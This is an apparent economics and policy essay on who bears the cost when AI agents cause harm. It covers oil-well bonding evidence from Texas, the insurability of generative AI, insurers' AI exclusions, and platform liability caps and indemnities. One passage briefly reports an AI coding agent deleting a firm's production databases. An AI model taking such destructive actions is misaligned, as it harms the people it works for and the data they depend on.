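The table gives the percentage of firms that left the industry each year, by size. Each year runs from March to February, so the column for 2002 covers the months in which firms first needed bonds. The figures include only firms that were producing before 1997.

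| Size of firm | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 8.4% | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

More than a quarter of the smallest firms left in a single year, while the exit rate among the largest stayed near 7%. Some of the small firms would probably have closed soon anyway, since the exit rate was a little lower in 2003 than in 2000, but that drop was much smaller than the earlier rise.

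Exit among the smallest firms had already risen in 2001, which suggests that something else was also hurting them or that some left early because they knew the rule was coming. As a check, Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which did not change its rules at that time, and found that the bond raised yearly exit by 7.5 percentage points. This is close to the 5 to 7 points estimated from the Texas data alone. The 2001 bill also proposed new fees, such as $300 for a producer with 25 or fewer wells, according to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001). These fees were small and would have started in September 2001, six months before the bonds.

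Small firms that stayed produced less. Output among the smallest 80% fell by about 5% when they became bonded, and Boomhower found no such drop at renewal time in other years. The Louisiana comparison gives a similar estimated drop of 7%, but the range runs from a 17% drop to a 3% rise, so it adds little evidence.

Many of the wells went to other owners. Among leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6% changed hands that year, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. The rate for their more productive leases rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Sales were concentrated in the month of a firm's deadline and the two months before it, as one would expect if owners did not want to buy a bond. Leases held by the largest fifth changed hands at the usual rate. Boomhower concludes that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

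### Fewer orphan wells

The rule's environmental benefits were large. Firms leaving the industry had orphaned about 16 wells a month in total before the rule, and they orphaned about 3 a month afterwards, even though the rule had pushed hundreds of firms out. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths of firms.

Boomhower counted orphan wells from a 2014 list that omits those the state had already plugged. The state had more time to plug older wells, so the list probably understates the number of orphan wells before the rule, and the actual drop after the rule may be larger than estimated.

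Violations of water protection rules also fell, by about a third among smaller firms. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that large drillers showed no meaningful change, and that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana. Many blowout records did not clearly identify the firm, so Boomhower could not show that small producers accounted for that drop.

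Boomhower roughly estimates that one orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, nearly all from the risk to groundwater. At that figure, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would avoid about $19 million of damage a year. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how often wells leak and how much households would pay to prevent leaks.

The rule may also have removed some careful small firms. Opponents had warned in 2001 that new and small producers without a track record would struggle to get bonds, the House Research Organization reported. In the summer of 2002, a producers' association complained that bond sellers could not keep up with demand. It said firms had tied up hundreds of millions of dollars as collateral, and that some with good environmental records were close to going out of business, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements*.

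The regulator replied that producers with bonds, cash or letters of credit already accounted for 95% of the state's oil. The 116 firms asking for an exemption produced 0.14%, and many would never earn enough to plug their wells.

Some careful firms probably left, but the evidence suggests that they were not typical of the firms that did. If the bond had mainly shut out careful firms, it would not have cut orphan wells and violations so sharply. The rule also concentrated the industry less than the exits suggest. Texas lost a large share of its smallest firms, but the regulator's figures show that those firms had produced very little oil.

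### Proof that a firm can pay

The histories are easier to reconcile if we consider whether firms had to prove they could pay. Before 2002, liability did not stop small Texas producers from operating old wells. It may even have helped them, because an old well was worth more to a firm that could abandon it than to one that would have to plug it. The bond requirement removed that advantage.

In the earlier example, the judgment-proof firm paid $400 per system and the large operator paid $1,400. If the law requires both to show that they can pay $1 million, the small firm has to buy insurance. An insurer that can check for the precaution will charge far less to a firm that takes it, so the small firm will take it. At the 34% loading that small employers pay for health insurance, coverage costs $1,340, and the precaution brings the small firm's total to $1,740. The small firm goes from paying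 $1,000 less per system than the large operator to paying $340 more, and its accidents fall by three-quarters. The oil-shipping and Bestfoods studies suggest that courts can get a similar effect without a bond, by making the company behind the small firm pay.

A bond requirement that is too small solves only part of the problem. Texas still has nearly 8,900 wells without an established owner, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells might not cover even two of them. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. On federal land, the average bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well, while cleanup cost about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*.

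Where bonds are this low, old wells still move to small firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) follows hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. About 8% change owners in a typical year, and the least valuable tend to go to firms smaller than the seller. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

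Some of these sales may be sensible, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well running longer. Wells that changed hands were more likely to still be producing. In the Resources Radio interview *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage says the analysis doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of a sale, since owners choose which wells to sell.

According to Armitage, if small firms pay more for a bond because they are more likely to go bankrupt, the price reflects a real cost they ought to bear. If they pay more only because the bond seller knows less about them, a stricter bond requirement also blocks useful sales. Both would probably happen with AI, since experience rating rarely rewards careful small firms.

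### From oil wells to AI agents

Some features of these industries apply to AI, perhaps more strongly. An oil producer needs at least a lease and a pump, but a firm can start selling an AI agent with little more than a subscription to someone else's model. Such a firm could serve thousands of customers while owning almost nothing. A large company could also run its agents through a subsidiary with few assets, as the tanker owners did with their ships.

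A clinic is less likely to behave this way because it has equipment, patients and a reputation that it would lose in bankruptcy, and running the agent is a minor part of its business. The judgment-proof problem is therefore probably worse among new companies that only sell agents than among ordinary small businesses that use one.

How soon harm shows up also matters. Ringleb and Wiggins studied diseases that took years to appear, by which time the firm responsible could have closed. The father in the ibuprofen case was in hospital within a week. A biased hiring tool is more like the hazards Ringleb and Wiggins studied, because applicants may not learn for years why employers kept rejecting them.

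A victim of an AI system may also have more firms to sue. If a small deployer cannot pay, a patient might still recover from the vendor or developer, especially under EU product liability law. A developer that expects this has a reason to be careful about which deployers it sells to. If a court finds only the deployer at fault, however, the patient cannot recover from the vendor or developer.

It would also be much harder to set the size of an AI bond. Texas knew roughly what it cost to plug a well and could base the bond on depth. An AI agent's mistake might cost a customer a few hundred dollars or put someone in hospital. If insurers responded to that uncertainty by charging every small deployer a high price or refusing cover, the rule would drive out careful firms along with careless ones. The Texas results came from a market where firms could buy bonds, although some complained about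 the terms.

Texas could also enforce its rule easily, because every producer already renewed a licence each year and the state had records of the wells. Some American states set insurance minimums for self-driving vehicles, which they can also register individually. But a clinic can switch on an AI booking agent without telling any regulator. Before enforcing a financial responsibility requirement for AI, a state would need a way to find the firms it applied to.

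## Can a small firm insure the AI it deploys?

Most small firms probably have some insurance for their AI today, but only because insurers wrote their ordinary policies without thinking about AI. American insurers have spent much of 2026 getting permission to remove that cover. Specialist insurers sell replacement policies, but these are often narrow, and their prices are hard to find.

The clinic in the ibuprofen case would have paid $40,000 of the $100,000 award under its ordinary policy. If that policy excluded AI, the clinic would pay all $100,000 and probably its own legal bills. In the earlier example, losing cover would also increase the small firm's cost disadvantage from about $300 per system to nearly $4,900.

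### Nine tests for a new risk

Insurers can insure only risks that they can price, afford and legally accept. Berliner turned this idea into nine criteria in 1982, and insurers still use them to judge new risks. Jia, Eling and Wang applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

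| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | Faulty code or bad medical advice could harm many people |
| Average loss | A typical claim of a manageable size | Fines and reputational damage can be large, and there are few past claims |
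| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate how often they occur | Data are scarce for now |
| Information | Roughly the same knowledge of the risk as the customer | Insurers struggle to check the system and how the customer manages it |
| Premium | A price that covers losses and that customers will pay | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps beyond what smaller businesses can afford |
| Limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
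| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Policymakers may object to insuring harmful or biased content |
| Law | Settled legal rules | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues graded each criterion on a three-colour scale, from minimal challenges to a violation of traditional insurance models. In a short summary of this work, the Geneva Association (2026) names the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap as the most serious problems. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The Geneva Association's own account is more reliable here, and the full report expects AI claims to become frequent enough in the medium term. Jia and colleagues also call their grading subjective, so a small difference in colour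 should not carry much weight.

The grades cover generative AI as a whole, from deepfake fraud to automated diagnosis, and a clinic's booking agent is easier to insure. The policy limits the insurer's loss on one award against the clinic to $60,000, although a fault shared by thousands of clinics could still cost the insurer a great deal. The average loss is also ordinary, because a bleeding stomach costs about the same to treat whether a receptionist or an agent approved the ibuprofen.

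The information gap is harder to close. An insurer cannot easily see which model the agent uses, what instructions the clinic gave it, or whether the vendor has changed it recently. A clinic that knows its agent is unreliable has the most reason to buy cover, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Suppose 500 customers each have an expected loss of $500 a year and another 500 each expect to lose $1,500. A price of $1,000 covers the insurer's losses if everyone buys. If half of the safer customers decide the price is too high and don't buy, the average expected loss among the rest is about $1,170. The insurer then has to raise its price, and more of the safer customers leave.

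Jia and colleagues found signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had suffered severe failures with it, were more interested in cover. But a firm that has had a severe failure may also be more careful afterwards.

### Cover that nobody priced

A general liability policy pays for injuries and damage that a business causes to other people. Older policies do not mention AI, so they can cover an injury caused by an AI agent even though the insurer never considered that risk. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). In their July 2026 blueprint for insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from this silent cover as of March.

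Most insurers have still not taken a position on AI losses. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND sorted American insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that explicitly cover them and those whose policies do neither. The third group was the largest, although the researchers identified it by elimination.

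Silent cover is a good deal for a small deployer while it lasts. The clinic can replace its receptionist with an agent and pay the same premium until it has a claim or the insurer asks about the change. If agents turn out to be riskier than receptionists, the insurer's other customers share the extra cost.

No one knows what the clinic's insurance will cover until someone makes a claim. The clinic's general liability insurer could argue that advice about ibuprofen is a professional service, which belongs under the clinic's malpractice policy. The malpractice insurer could reply that no doctor or nurse gave the advice. The clinic would then have to go to court, which might order either insurer to pay.

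Cover usually depends on the kind of legal claim rather than on the technology, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick. If the same agent leaked patients' records, the clinic would probably turn to its cyber policy. If a hiring tool rejected older applicants, the employer would turn to its employment practices policy, which covers claims by workers and applicants.

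Some losses involve no lawsuit. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with an AI coding agent that deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software in April 2026. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people, so it would not replace a firm's own data. A cyber policy might, but some pay only when an attacker caused the damage.

Even so, in the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 60% of companies with over 50 employees believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI risks. Smaller firms were less likely to believe this and may have been more realistic. Insurers may be overconfident too. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, who decide which risks to insure there, thought their customers managed AI adequately. But in another survey, only one business in five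 reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers had the same problem with hacking. Ordinary policies turned out to cover data breaches that nobody had priced, and in 2019 a Lloyd's bulletin required insurers to make clear whether they covered such losses, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*. Insurers wrote exclusions, and a separate cyber insurance market grew alongside them.

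Trout and colleagues also want regulators to set a date for ending silent AI cover. They argue that insurers cannot price a risk they do not track, or learn from claims scattered across a dozen kinds of policy. The argument is sound for insurers. A small deployer would gain certainty but would have to start paying for cover it now gets free.

### Permission to exclude AI

The Insurance Services Office, or ISO, drafts standard wording that appears in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional AI exclusions, which its parent company, Verisk, described for Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

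- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a firm's products and completed work.

Form CG 40 47 would exclude the father's claim from the clinic's general liability policy, while CG 40 48 would not. CG 35 08 is more of a concern for the vendor that sold the agent.

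ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses". This includes AI agents, because they run on models that generate text. Trout and colleagues think the definition works for an exclusion but groups together two different risks. A chatbot gives an answer and waits, while an agent can move money or delete files. If an insurer uses this wording to avoid the risk of agents, its customers also lose cover for simple chatbots.

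The phrase "arising out of" leaves much open to dispute. Suppose a receptionist reads an AI summary of a patient's message and books the wrong appointment. Both the summary and the receptionist contributed to the mistake. American courts often read the phrase broadly, but they also tend to resolve doubts about an exclusion in the customer's favour.

Some insurers have gone much further than ISO. According to Hinton, W. R. Berkley filed an exclusion for specialist policies that applies to any use of AI, including a vendor's AI, staff training and public statements about the technology. Fenwick reports similar "absolute" exclusions in employment practices and directors' liability policies. These exclusions could matter more to ordinary deployers than the ISO forms do. An employer that screens applicants with a vendor's software risks the kind of discrimination claim at issue in the Workday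 case, and it would expect its employment practices policy to cover that claim.

CSIS, citing The Information, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April. An insurer with an approved exclusion can add it to every policy, to a few risky ones or to none. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American were among the first to request exclusions, according to S&P Global, but AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion.

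The share of policies that now contain an AI exclusion is unknown. Hinton notes that the RAND researchers had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms. The 80% figure refers to approvals, not to the share of customers who have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using the forms soon, and CSIS thinks exclusions could become the norm at the next round of renewals. Both forecasts are plausible, since companies rarely file forms they never intend to use.

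Fenwick warns that an insurer may also remove cover by changing a definition or the policy's basic wording instead of adding an obvious exclusion, and that the customer may not notice until it makes a claim. Fenwick recommends reading all the policies together and negotiating custom wording, or setting up a captive insurer to fill the gaps. A company running agents for five thousand clinics can afford this, but a single clinic will probably accept whatever renewal its broker sends.

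Trout and colleagues propose an exclusion for agents that could be harsher for small firms than the ISO forms. They recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, such as false answers, outages and defects, because a fault at one developer could affect thousands of customers at once. The clinic, however, mainly needs to insure against a false answer about ibuprofen.

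Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without good logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from how the customer set it up. A large operator probably has those logs, but the clinic would depend on its vendor, which may not want to hand over records showing that its own product was at fault.

### What specialist insurers offer

Several insurers now cover AI explicitly, some through separate policies and others by adding wording to existing ones. The examples in the table come mainly from Hinton and CSIS. The last column uses each description to judge whether the policy would cover the father's claim, but the answer would depend on the policy's full wording.

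| Seller | What it covers | Would it help the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses to deployers, developers and others from poor performance, false answers, bias and similar failures | Possibly |
| Armilla and AIUC | Separate policies for AI risks | Possibly |
| CFC | Explicit AI wording in seven of its product lines since June 2026 | Possibly, depending on the product |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | No, because nobody attacked the agent |
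| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, disputes over data rights and breaches of the EU AI Act, for firms building their own AI applications | No, because the clinic bought its agent |
| QBE | Fines under the EU AI Act | No, because the father's claim is not a fine |

Cover often depends on what the customer can prove. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool only after evaluating the tool, and Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI, according to CSIS. QBE requires customers to show that they comply with the Act's governance rules, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. A performance policy can pay out simply because the tool did worse than promised, whereas liability cover normally requires a claim from someone else.

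CSIS puts the highest coverage limits at $25–50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage as insurers now offer. A small firm is better placed in this respect, because a clinic facing a $100,000 claim doesn't need a $50 million limit.

Access is a bigger difficulty. When the RAND researchers looked, nobody had filed a separate AI policy in the admitted market, which consists of state-licensed insurers. Small American businesses usually buy their insurance there, often as a package. A clinic that wanted a separate policy would probably need a specialist broker and an unlicensed insurer, and state guarantee funds usually do not protect customers if such an insurer fails. A small firm can much more easily get an ordinary policy with AI wording built in, such as CFC's.

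Trout and colleagues call the specialist products expensive and in short supply. Few prices are published because insurers usually quote for this kind of cover individually. In a survey by Jia and colleagues, over 70% of firms with more than 50 employees said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that included generative AI, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms did. Jia and colleagues call the overall willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution, which is sensible because respondents did not have to buy the insurance.

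Suppose the clinic spends $5,000 a year on insurance and would pay another $500 (10%) to cover the agent. At the 34% loading that small employers pay for health insurance, $500 would cover an expected loss of about $370 a year. That is enough if the agent causes a $100,000 claim no more than about once every 270 years. A well-tested booking agent might be that safe, but no insurer has the claims data to show it.

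The insurer also has to check the clinic's AI agent. If the insurer pays an expert $1,000 to do this, it loses money on a $500 premium. The same check would cost a company with 5,000 clinics 20 cents per clinic. Basing premiums on tests therefore helps a careful small firm only if someone else pays for most of the testing.

The vendor could pay to have its agent certified, and if insurers accepted that one certificate, every clinic using the agent could rely on it. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers helped found in 1894 to deal with the fire risks of electrical equipment. A shopkeeper did not need to hire an engineer to examine a lamp, because the laboratory had already tested that kind. AI agents are harder to certify because the vendor can change them overnight and each customer sets them up differently.

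One standard, AIUC-1, requires agents to pass tests every quarter. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, employs Trout and sells AI insurance, so it would benefit if insurers adopted the standard. Trout and colleagues admit that the standard is more burdensome than its rivals. A vendor with five thousand customers could bear the cost of quarterly testing much more easily than one with five, so the scheme might protect small deployers at the expense of small vendors.

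### How often deployers face claims

This would matter little if small deployers never had claims, and so far the public record contains few. The RAND researchers examined a database of incidents and another of lawsuits. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 concerned misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers "barely register in the data yet".

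These numbers give a rough upper limit on the number of lawsuits against deployers. At most 99 of the 249 could be about how someone used a model or what it produced, and some of those were probably against developers too. But the databases record only cases that became public. If the clinic's insurer privately paid the father $60,000, neither database would show it. A count limited to generative AI may also leave out incidents involving older kinds of AI, such as software that only scores job applicants.

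A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re seems to contradict this. It counts more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025 and concludes that businesses using other companies' tools carry most of the risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Patent and copyright cases make up about 23% of those lawsuits, compared with 60% in the RAND study, so the two studies evidently count and classify lawsuits differently.

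The Gallagher Re figures still do not show that deployers are losing many cases. The report's conclusion is about who would bear a loss that ordinary policies don't cover, and a firm can bear that risk for years without being sued. Gallagher Re also produced the report with Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance. The growth in lawsuits is more worrying, since the number rose by 137% in the latest year, after rising by 59% the year before.

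Insurers' claims are a better guide to cost. Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, said in November 2026 that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of its industry's losses. The cases it was tracking could cost insurers about $100 million, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026). Its examples were vehicle accidents involving allegedly faulty AI safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over executives' statements about AI, which have little in common with a clinic's use of an AI booking agent.

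Allianz thinks this $100 million total is far too low. Hinton explains in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026) that most insurers cannot yet track AI claims and often file them under cyber or product liability, and that employees may use AI without telling anyone. Allianz has an interest in making the risk sound large, but its explanation is believable. Even so, $100 million spread over a million businesses is $100 each, and surely more than a million businesses now use AI. If insurers had missed nine-tenths of the losses, the average would be $1,000, and both averages cover losses from all years, not just one.

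For most small deployers, then, AI claims probably still cost little. But one firm can suffer a ruinous loss even when the average cost is low, and people buy insurance to cover that kind of loss.

### Uninsured without knowing it

There is little evidence that insurance prices are pushing small deployers out of AI today. Most have not tried to buy specialist cover, and many may still be covered at no extra charge by existing policies that don't mention AI. The more immediate danger is that a firm renews its policy without noticing an AI exclusion and keeps using its agent, believing it is insured until somebody sues.

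CSIS argues that for many businesses, losing insurance cover is almost the same as a ban. That is true where customers insist on proof of insurance, as hospitals may but patients booking at a clinic do not. A start-up selling agents to hospitals may lose a contract because it cannot show a certificate, even if its product has never hurt anyone, while a large rival can show that it has the funds to cover claims itself.

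If firms aren't required to carry insurance, widespread AI exclusions may leave risky small firms in business. A judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay a large damages award, had little reason to buy insurance in the first place, so it loses little when insurers withdraw. An established clinic has much more to lose, so a careful clinic has more reason than a thinly funded start-up to give up its AI agent.

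The clinic could also try to make the agent's supplier pay for the agent's mistakes. The supplier may be much better able to absorb a $100,000 loss, but it also writes the contract and can use it to limit its own liability.

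## Do AI and cloud platforms take on the risk or pass it to customers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pass most of the risk to their customers. If an AI system hurts someone, the business that deployed it can usually recover no more from the platform than it paid in fees over the past year. The main exception is copyright, where the platforms promise to defend paying customers and pay the damages.

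These contracts determine how much of an award the clinic, or the vendor that supplied its agent, can recover from the platform. They do not stop the father in the ibuprofen case from suing the platform himself.

### A year of fees

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern businesses that build its Claude models into their own products. Apart from indemnities, neither side can owe the other more than the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. The limit applies even if Anthropic was negligent or the customer sues under strict product liability. Anthropic also rules out paying for indirect losses such as lost profits.

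A customer may get less than the cap, or nothing at all. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise accurate answers. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and it must warn its own users to check factual claims. Disputes go to private arbitration instead of court.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026 and still lists a cap tied to twelve months of spending. Google's cap is also twelve months of fees, or $5,000 for a free service. Microsoft and Amazon have long used the same twelve-month measure in their standard cloud agreements.

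Some products come with less protection. Google Cloud limits its liability for preview versions to $25,000 or the customer's ordinary cap, whichever is lower. Shops that supply product listings to OpenAI can recover at most $1,000 from it and must indemnify it.

### The exception for copyright

If someone claims that a paying customer's use of Claude infringes their intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment. The promise covers claims about Claude's outputs and Anthropic's training data, and the twelve-month cap does not apply to it. OpenAI and Google make similar promises. Microsoft has made one since 2023 to customers who leave the filters on in its Copilot products, and Amazon makes one for some of its own AI services.

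The promises come with conditions, and a small business could easily break one without realising it.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claim over unedited output | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Claim over output the customer edited | Does not pay to the extent that the edit led to the claim | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Claim after the customer turned off filters | No specific exclusion | Does not pay | Does not pay |
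| Harm from an agent's actions | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer is responsible | Customer is "solely responsible" |

OpenAI's current *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, exclude from protection any output that the customer has modified or combined with another company's products. Read strictly, this exclusion could apply to most software built on a model. Suppose a marketing agency generates a picture, changes the colours and sells it to a client, and a photographer then recognises her own work in it. The agency may have lost its protection under Google's or OpenAI's terms by changing the colours, but it would have a better case under Anthropic's because the copied part was there before the edit.

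The platforms have good reasons to treat copyright claims differently from injury claims. They chose the training data, and customers cannot inspect it. Copyright claims are also cheaper to defend together, since one court ruling on training data could settle the question for thousands of customers, while an injury claim may depend on what one clinic told its agent to do.

But a false answer about ibuprofen also comes from the model, and the clinic can't correct the model's knowledge of drugs, just as it can't remove a novel from the training data. The best argument for making the clinic pay is that it could have blocked medical questions. That argument is much weaker when the agent gets an ordinary task wrong, such as reading a date, because the clinic could only have avoided the error by not using the agent.

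### Who answers for an agent

As platforms began selling agents, they added terms that make customers responsible for what the agents do. Google Cloud's terms for agents, added on 8 April 2025 according to its change log, make the customer responsible for an agent's actions, for deciding what data and systems it can reach, and for supervising it. Under the same terms, an agent's actions do not count as generated output, so Google's copyright promise for generated output would probably not apply if an agent found a photographer's picture online and posted it on the clinic's website.

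OpenAI has similar terms for dots, its personal agents, which can buy things and communicate on a customer's behalf. The customer is responsible for what the agents do, share and buy, and has to set limits and review their work.

Medical advice is even further outside the platforms' promises. Google Cloud forbids customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice, but allows them to use it for scheduling. A clinic running its booking agent on Google would therefore have complied with the rules until the agent answered the question about ibuprofen. OpenAI also does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment.

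Customers may also have to pay the platform's losses. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let OpenAI require a customer to cover other people's claims related to the customer's application, and the twelve-month cap did not limit that payment. Anthropic's version is narrower, covering claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies. But the daughter's question about ibuprofen was an input, so a broad reading might include the father's claim.

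Colorado's ban on such clauses covers only discrimination, so it does not help with injuries.

### A $2 million claim

Suppose a small software company pays a platform $20,000 a year for the model behind its booking agent. The agent gives a patient dangerous advice, and a court orders the company to pay $2 million. Even if the company can show that the platform broke the contract and that the award is not an indirect loss, it recovers only $20,000 and must cover the other $1.98 million itself. If it signed up three months ago, it recovers $5,000.

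Say the company has $500,000 in assets and a $1 million insurance policy that does not exclude AI. With the platform's $20,000, the patient can collect $1.52 million, which leaves $480,000 unpaid. The patient could try to get the rest from the platform directly. Under terms like OpenAI's in 2025, the platform could then seek reimbursement from the software company, which would have no money left.

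If the $2 million claim had instead come from a photographer whose picture the model had reproduced, the platform would have paid all of it and the legal fees, as long as the company had met the conditions.

Each contract in the chain can add another cap. Suppose the clinic pays the software company $1,200 a year under a contract with the same twelve-month limit. The clinic could then pass on at most $1,200 of the father's $100,000. The software company might recover that $1,200 from the platform, but the clinic and its insurer would still bear $98,800.

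The same cap protects large customers much better. Suppose every $20,000 of yearly use carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $2 million claim for which the platform is at fault:

- The small company has an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Its cap would pay $20,000 once in a thousand years, which is worth $20 a year, or 1% of the expected loss.
- A customer spending $20 million a year expects one such claim a year. Its cap is $20 million, enough for ten claims, so it would recover almost everything.

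Both customers pay the same price per unit of AI and have the same cap relative to their fees, so the difference comes from pooling. The calculation assumes that the cap resets each year and that the platform doesn't dispute every claim, but it understates the advantage of size in one respect, because a customer spending $20 million can often negotiate a higher cap.

Platforms would have trouble offering small customers much more. If a platform paid the full $2 million per claim for customers who each spend $20,000 a year, one claim a year per 100 customers would use up all of its revenue from them. It also charges the same for text whether the customer is writing jokes or answering questions about warfarin, so it would have to raise everyone's price or examine how each customer uses the model. Customers might also test their agents less if someone else paid for the mistakes, a problem insurers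 call moral hazard. A cap based on fees keeps the platform's possible loss in proportion to its income.

### The developers' own insurance

AI developers cannot easily insure these losses either. OpenAI reportedly has at most about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. That would pay for 150 claims of $2 million, or 3,000 claims of $100,000, the size of the father's. If 5,000 clinics used the same agent and a faulty update hurt one patient at each, claims of $100,000 would total $500 million.

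Developers also need this money for lawsuits over their own conduct. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover, to settle authors' copyright claims. CSIS reports that Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet, and the company has reportedly considered using investors' funds for future settlements. OpenAI faces copyright suits from *The New York Times* and a group of authors, and a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

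An unlimited indemnity is therefore worth only what the company offering it can pay. If a new developer offered the same copyright indemnity as Anthropic, customers would have less reason to rely on it. A $1.5 billion settlement would bankrupt most start-ups before any customer made a claim.

A developer that cannot buy enough insurance can set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The developer pays the captive a yearly premium, which the captive invests and uses to pay claims. This spreads the cost of claims over several years. A captive can also buy cover from reinsurers, which insure insurers and often do not sell to ordinary businesses.

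Without a reinsurer, though, the captive holds only the developer's own money. If the captive has $300 million and faces a $1.5 billion claim, the developer must find the other $1.2 billion. A captive therefore suits a company that already has a lot of capital and fairly predictable losses. It also means that fewer outsiders examine the developer's risks.

### Selling the work with the liability included

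Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that taking responsibility for AI will become a valuable business. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of checking its work falls much more slowly because checking takes human time. As the gap widens, a business can afford to have AI do far more work than it can afford to check.

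For example, suppose an agent handles a conversation with a patient for 2 cents, and having a receptionist spend a minute checking it costs 50 cents. Suppose also that one conversation in a million leads to a $100,000 claim, an average of 10 cents per conversation. A vendor could charge 15 cents, promise to pay any claims, and make 3 cents on average. The clinic would save 37 cents compared with paying 52 cents for the AI and the check.

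This arrangement has limits. The vendor has a strong reason to prevent claims, because each costs it $100,000, but it would not spend 50 cents checking each conversation to save 10 cents. The father would get his money without having to sue a clinic that can't pay, but he would still have gone to hospital because nobody had checked the answer.

Catalini and colleagues call this kind of business "Liability-as-a-Service". They expect a firm's value to depend less on how much its AI can produce than on whether it can absorb rare, large losses and price them reliably. They also expect network effects, with a trusted service becoming more valuable as more people use it. For example, a vendor with more customers could see more failures, set more accurate prices and so attract still more customers.

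Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to let one person do work on the scale of a traditional start-up. But that person could not credibly promise to pay for a $2 million mistake. A small firm might therefore do the work as well as a large one and still lose the contract to a firm that can guarantee the work.

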